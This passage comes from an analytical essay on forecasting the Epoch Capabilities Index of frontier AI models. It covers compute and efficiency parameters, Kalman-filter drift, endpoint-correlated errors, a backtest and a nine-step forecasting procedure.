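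The next record was further ahead of the forecast. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports its ECI as 173.4, with Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. That is 4.4 points, or 1.2 standard deviations, above the year-end forecast, which gave a result at least that high about one chance in nine.

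The final figure for 2026 could be higher still. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), and Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) lists it and Fable 5.2 as the top two models on the index. Hong also reports that neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when tested on Epoch's real work tasks. The compact model forecasts the index, and even an accurate forecast may be of little use for predicting how well AI models do such work.

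If the year ends at 173.4, the gain for 2026 is 18.3 points. Updating on that gain raises the mean of g from 13.9 to 15.1 and lowers the standard deviation to 1.6. The forecast for the end of 2027 then becomes 188.5, give or take 3.4. These figures are provisional because they compare a November score with one from the September 1 data. If every model's score is one point higher in the November edition, the true gain is 17.3 and the mean of g is 14.9.

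### What the ECI cannot separate

The updates halve the uncertainty about g but reduce the uncertainty about each of its components by only about a quarter or less. In the prior built from runs of a detailed model, a was 10 ± 2.5 and yearly growth in effective compute was 1.2 ± 0.25 powers of ten. The gains from 2024 and 2025 raise these estimates to about 10.9 ± 1.8 and 1.28 ± 0.21. The data also create a negative correlation between the two, since a higher value of a now requires slower growth in effective compute.

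For a forecast in which nothing changes, this does no harm. It becomes a problem if compute growth slows.

Suppose g is 15 and compute grows fivefold a year. Efficiency growth of threefold a year fits if a is 12.8, and sixfold fits equally well if a is 10.2. Now suppose c halves, so compute grows only 2.2-fold a year. If efficiency keeps improving at its old rate, the frontier gains 10.5 points a year in the first case and 11.5 in the second.

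But efficiency may not keep improving at its old rate. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, efficiency growth eventually slows in proportion to growth in experimental compute. If growth in experimental compute slows as much as growth in training compute, both c and s halve, and the gain falls to 7.5 points whatever the value of a.

One more parameter covers the range between these assumptions. Let h be the factor by which compute growth changes, and let ρ be the share of efficiency growth that changes along with it:

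$$g_{\text{new}} = a\left[hc + s(1 - \rho + \rho h)\right]$$

The table shows the yearly gain in points after compute growth halves (h = 0.5). The last row uses the growth rates assumed for early 2026 in METR's eight-parameter model.

| Growth before the slowdown | a | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5-fold, efficiency 3-fold | 12.8 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Compute 5-fold, efficiency 6-fold | 10.2 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
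| Compute 2.6-fold, efficiency 5-fold | 13.5 | 12.2 | 9.9 | 7.5 |

Before the slowdown, all nine cases predict exactly 15 points a year. No amount of ECI data from that period can choose between them.

If efficiency keeps its old pace, the loss from halving c is a × c/2, so a forecaster who knows a and c doesn't need s. Other data can help estimate a. Epoch AI uses the training compute of individual models to separate the effects of compute and software. This works because models released around the same time can differ widely in compute, whereas the frontier provides only one growth rate.

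The Llama 3.1 models can be used to estimate how scores rise with compute, but the estimate depends on which models are compared. They share the same training text, so their compute is roughly proportional to their number of parameters. In Epoch AI's data, the model with 8 billion parameters scores 115.3 and the one with 405 billion scores 129.0. The larger model used 51 times as much compute and scored 13.6 points higher, a slope of about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. The slope is 10.8 between the 8-billion and 70-billion models, but only 4.6 between the 70-billion and 405-billion models. For Llama 2, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 15 points for a tenfold increase in compute, assuming those models also shared the same text.

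When ρ is zero, values of a from 8 to 15 would put the gain after the slowdown between about 12.2 and 9.7 points. Changing ρ from 0 to 1 can affect the gain more than varying a across that whole range, and a comparison of Llama models provides no information about ρ.

A forecaster can use a detailed model to estimate ρ, which measures how strongly growth in algorithmic efficiency responds to growth in compute. They could run a model such as GATE or the AI Futures Model twice with the same parameters, once on the expected compute path and once with compute growth halved, and compare how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency growth falls by a quarter when compute growth falls by half, ρ is 0.5. Repeating this for hundreds of parameter sets gives a prior for ρ, and comparing the two paths after one, three and five years shows how long the response takes. The prior's accuracy depends on the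 detailed model's research equation. For example, Whitfill and colleagues' main model fixes ρ at 1 in the long run because it leaves out labor, and adding researchers, human or AI, would lower it.

It also matters which kind of compute grows more slowly. A company that stops making its training runs larger but keeps expanding its experiments would reduce c without reducing s.

Once a slowdown has begun, the ECI does provide evidence about ρ, but slowly. Suppose one forecaster expects gains of 11 points a year and another expects 7.5, and each yearly gain still has an error of 3 points. One year of data would typically favor the correct forecaster by only about 2 to 1, and three years by about 8 to 1. If they instead expected 10.5 and 11.5, it would take decades of data to tell which was right.

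### Errors from shared endpoints

The updates above treat the errors in the two gains as independent, but they aren't, because o1's score at the end of 2024 is the end of the first gain and the start of the second. If that score is 2 points too high, the gain for 2024 is 2 points too high and the gain for 2025 is 2 points too low.

Suppose each year-end score has an independent error with standard deviation e. Each gain then has an error variance of 2e², and the errors in the two gains have a covariance of −e², or a correlation of −0.5. If the error in each gain has a standard deviation of 3, e is about 2.1.

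With constant growth, o1's score now cancels out, leaving only the total gain of 28.9 points over two years, which has an error of 3. The average gain of 14.45 points a year therefore has an error of 1.5, instead of the 2.1 that independent errors would give. Combining this average with the prior gives an estimate of 14.1 ± 1.4, so assuming independence made the estimate look less certain than it was.

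Other errors, such as one in the distance between the index's two reference models, push the correlation the opposite way.

| Correlation between the two errors | Estimate of g |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 14.1 ± 1.4 |
| 0 | 13.9 ± 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 13.7 ± 2.2 |

Release dates also produce a negative correlation, because a delayed release moves points from one year's gain to the next. Such a delay does not affect an estimate based on the total.

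### A growth rate that drifts

The ECI probably hasn't grown at a constant rate, since Epoch AI estimates that its growth rate nearly doubled in 2024. If the model assumes constant growth, old and new observations count equally, so after a long record the estimate would take many years to reflect a change like this.

A Kalman filter handles this by letting the true growth rate change a little every year. Let m be the current estimate of g, P its variance, q the standard deviation of the yearly change, and y the new gain. Each year the forecaster first increases the variance to allow for drift, then updates:

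$$P^- = P + q^2, \qquad K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + 3^2}$$

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + K(y - m), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1 - K)P^-$$

K is the share of each surprise that enters the estimate. With q = 0, these formulas give the same results as the original updates.

Suppose q is 2. After the update for the 2024 gain, m is 14.9 as before and P is 5.76. For 2025, drift raises the variance to 9.76, so K is 0.52. The 2025 gain of 12.4 is 2.5 points below the estimate and lowers it to 13.6. A year-end score of 173.4 in 2026 would then raise the estimate to 15.9, compared with 15.1 if growth is assumed constant.

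The two versions differ more as the record gets longer. K settles at about 0.48 when q is 2, so the latest gain always gets about half of the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Without drift, an eleventh gain would get 9%. If growth then jumped from 8 to 15 points a year, the estimate would rise in the first year by 3.4 points with drift and by 0.6 without it.

Faster learning makes the filter more sensitive to noise. With gains of 10.5 and 18.4, as in the earlier example where o1 comes out a few weeks later, the estimate after 2025 would be 14.9 instead of 13.6. Part of that difference is the endpoint problem again. A filter can track the level of the frontier, L, as well as its growth:

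$$L_t = L_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad g_t = g_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad z_t = L_t + v_t$$

Here w is the yearly drift, z is the published year-end score, and v is its error. Because each score enters once, the filter accounts for the shared endpoints. The two growth estimates move somewhat closer together, to 14.0 and 14.8.

| Version | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Constant growth, independent errors | 169.0 ± 3.5 |
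| Constant growth, shared endpoints | 169.6 ± 3.7 |
| Drifting growth, independent errors | 168.7 ± 4.2 |
| Drifting growth, shared endpoints | 169.4 ± 4.5 |

The added complexity changes the one-year forecast by less than a point, but drift widens the range over longer periods. For the end of 2028, with independent errors, constant growth gives 197 ± 8 and drifting growth gives 196 ± 11. A simple extrapolation by Ho and colleagues gives about 4.4 on their original scale for October 2028, or about 192 ECI points. The constant-growth model gives 194 for that month, so the two forecasts differ by much less than their uncertainty.

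Three yearly gains are far too few to estimate q. A forecaster has to choose q from runs of a detailed model, or from a finer series such as all record-setting models. The filter also assumes that growth changes through many small shifts. After a sudden change, like the arrival of reasoning models, the filter adjusts too slowly at first and then stays too responsive once growth is steady again.

### Adding a discrepancy term

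Drift can represent a change in growth but not its cause. If the equation leaves out a process, a discrepancy term δ gives the resulting error somewhere to go besides a, c and s:

$$y_t = a(c_t + s_t) + \delta_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Suppose δ has a mean of zero, a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of 0.8 from one year to the next. If measurement errors are independent, the gains for 2024 and 2025 give a g of 13.4 ± 2.7 instead of 13.9 ± 1.9. The forecast gain for 2026 is 13.7 ± 4.0, almost the same as before. Including the discrepancy δ mainly makes us less sure how much of the growth comes from compute and efficiency. This matters in a slowdown because δ may not fall when compute growth does.

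A mean of zero is probably the wrong choice here, because the clearest omission from the equation is AI's help with AI research, which should speed up progress more and more over time.

In the earlier calculations with METR's eight-parameter model, AI raised research output in October 2026 by 18% to 70%, which suggests how large the effect could be. In the case where efficiency grows sixfold a year, efficiency contributes 7.9 of the 15 points. If AI helped little in 2024 and 2025, the extra research output would add 18% to 70% of that contribution, or 1.4 to 5.5 points a year, by late 2026.

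The 2026 surprise of 4.4 points falls within that range, but it is weak evidence of an effect from AI's help, because the forecast had a standard deviation of 3.5 points even without one. Still, a prior in which the discrepancy starts near zero and grows would be more reasonable than one in which it fades. Comparing runs of a detailed model with and without AI assistance could provide an estimate of how the discrepancy changes over time.

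### A backtest of the example

In a backtest, the forecaster predicts each gain using only the earlier gains. The table compares the results of assuming constant growth and independent errors with those of repeating the previous year's gain.

| End of | Forecast | Result | Result minus forecast | Same, repeating the last gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 138.2 ± 5.0 | 142.7 | +4.5 | — |
| 2025 | 157.6 ± 3.8 | 155.1 | −2.5 | −4.1 |
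| 2026 | 169.0 ± 3.5 | 173.4 so far | +4.4 | +5.9 |

The compact model does better than the baseline in both years, and all three results fall within the 90% ranges. Never updating the prior would have given a smaller error for 2025 (0.4) but a larger one for 2026 (6.3). Three forecasts are too few to rank the methods or to show that the ranges are well calibrated.

The test is also easier than real forecasting. Whoever chose the prior mean of 12 already knew the results for 2024 and 2025, and the scores come from the 2026 edition of the index, which didn't exist at the end of 2024.

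### The procedure

A forecaster with a real detailed model could carry out the whole process as follows.

1. Define the target, such as the highest ECI of any model released by December 31. Save the data edition, and decide how to treat late releases, corrections and missing scores.
2. Run the detailed model several hundred times with different parameters, using only information from before the first observation. Save the yearly growth of compute and efficiency from each run. Repeat the runs with slower compute growth to estimate ρ, and without AI assistance to estimate δ.
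3. Fit the compact model to each run. Since the detailed model doesn't output the ECI, estimate a separately from models with known training compute.
4. Draw several thousand sets of a, c, s and ρ. Keep the correlations between parameters, and make the distribution wider than the runs alone suggest, because the detailed model's structure may be wrong.
5. Choose the observation error, its correlation between years, the drift q and the prior for δ. Write these choices down before looking at their effect on the latest forecast.
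6. Backtest the model one year at a time, and compare it with a forecast of no change and with repeating the last gain. Use the data editions that existed at each date if they are available.
7. Start from the original prior, as the FaIR calibrations do, and weight each parameter set by how well it matches the whole record, including separate data on compute. If a few sets get most of the weight, draw more sets or a wider range.
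8. Publish the forecast with its range, the parameter sets, the random seed and a version number.
9. A year later, score the saved forecast first. If it missed by more than about two standard deviations, check the data and the equation before updating. Then reload the entire series and return to step 7.

The version numbers can follow FaIR's system. The fit to 2024 and 2025, using data as of September 1, 2026, would be v1.0.0. Adding the final result for 2026 would make it v1.0.1, replacing the invented prior with one from a detailed model would make it v1.1.0, and adding drift would make it v2.0.0.

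None of the AI forecasts described so far is shown to go through all nine steps. METR's eight-parameter model was not fitted to the detailed model's runs or backtested. Epoch AI's forecast of the ECI has no prior from a detailed model and no parameter for compute.
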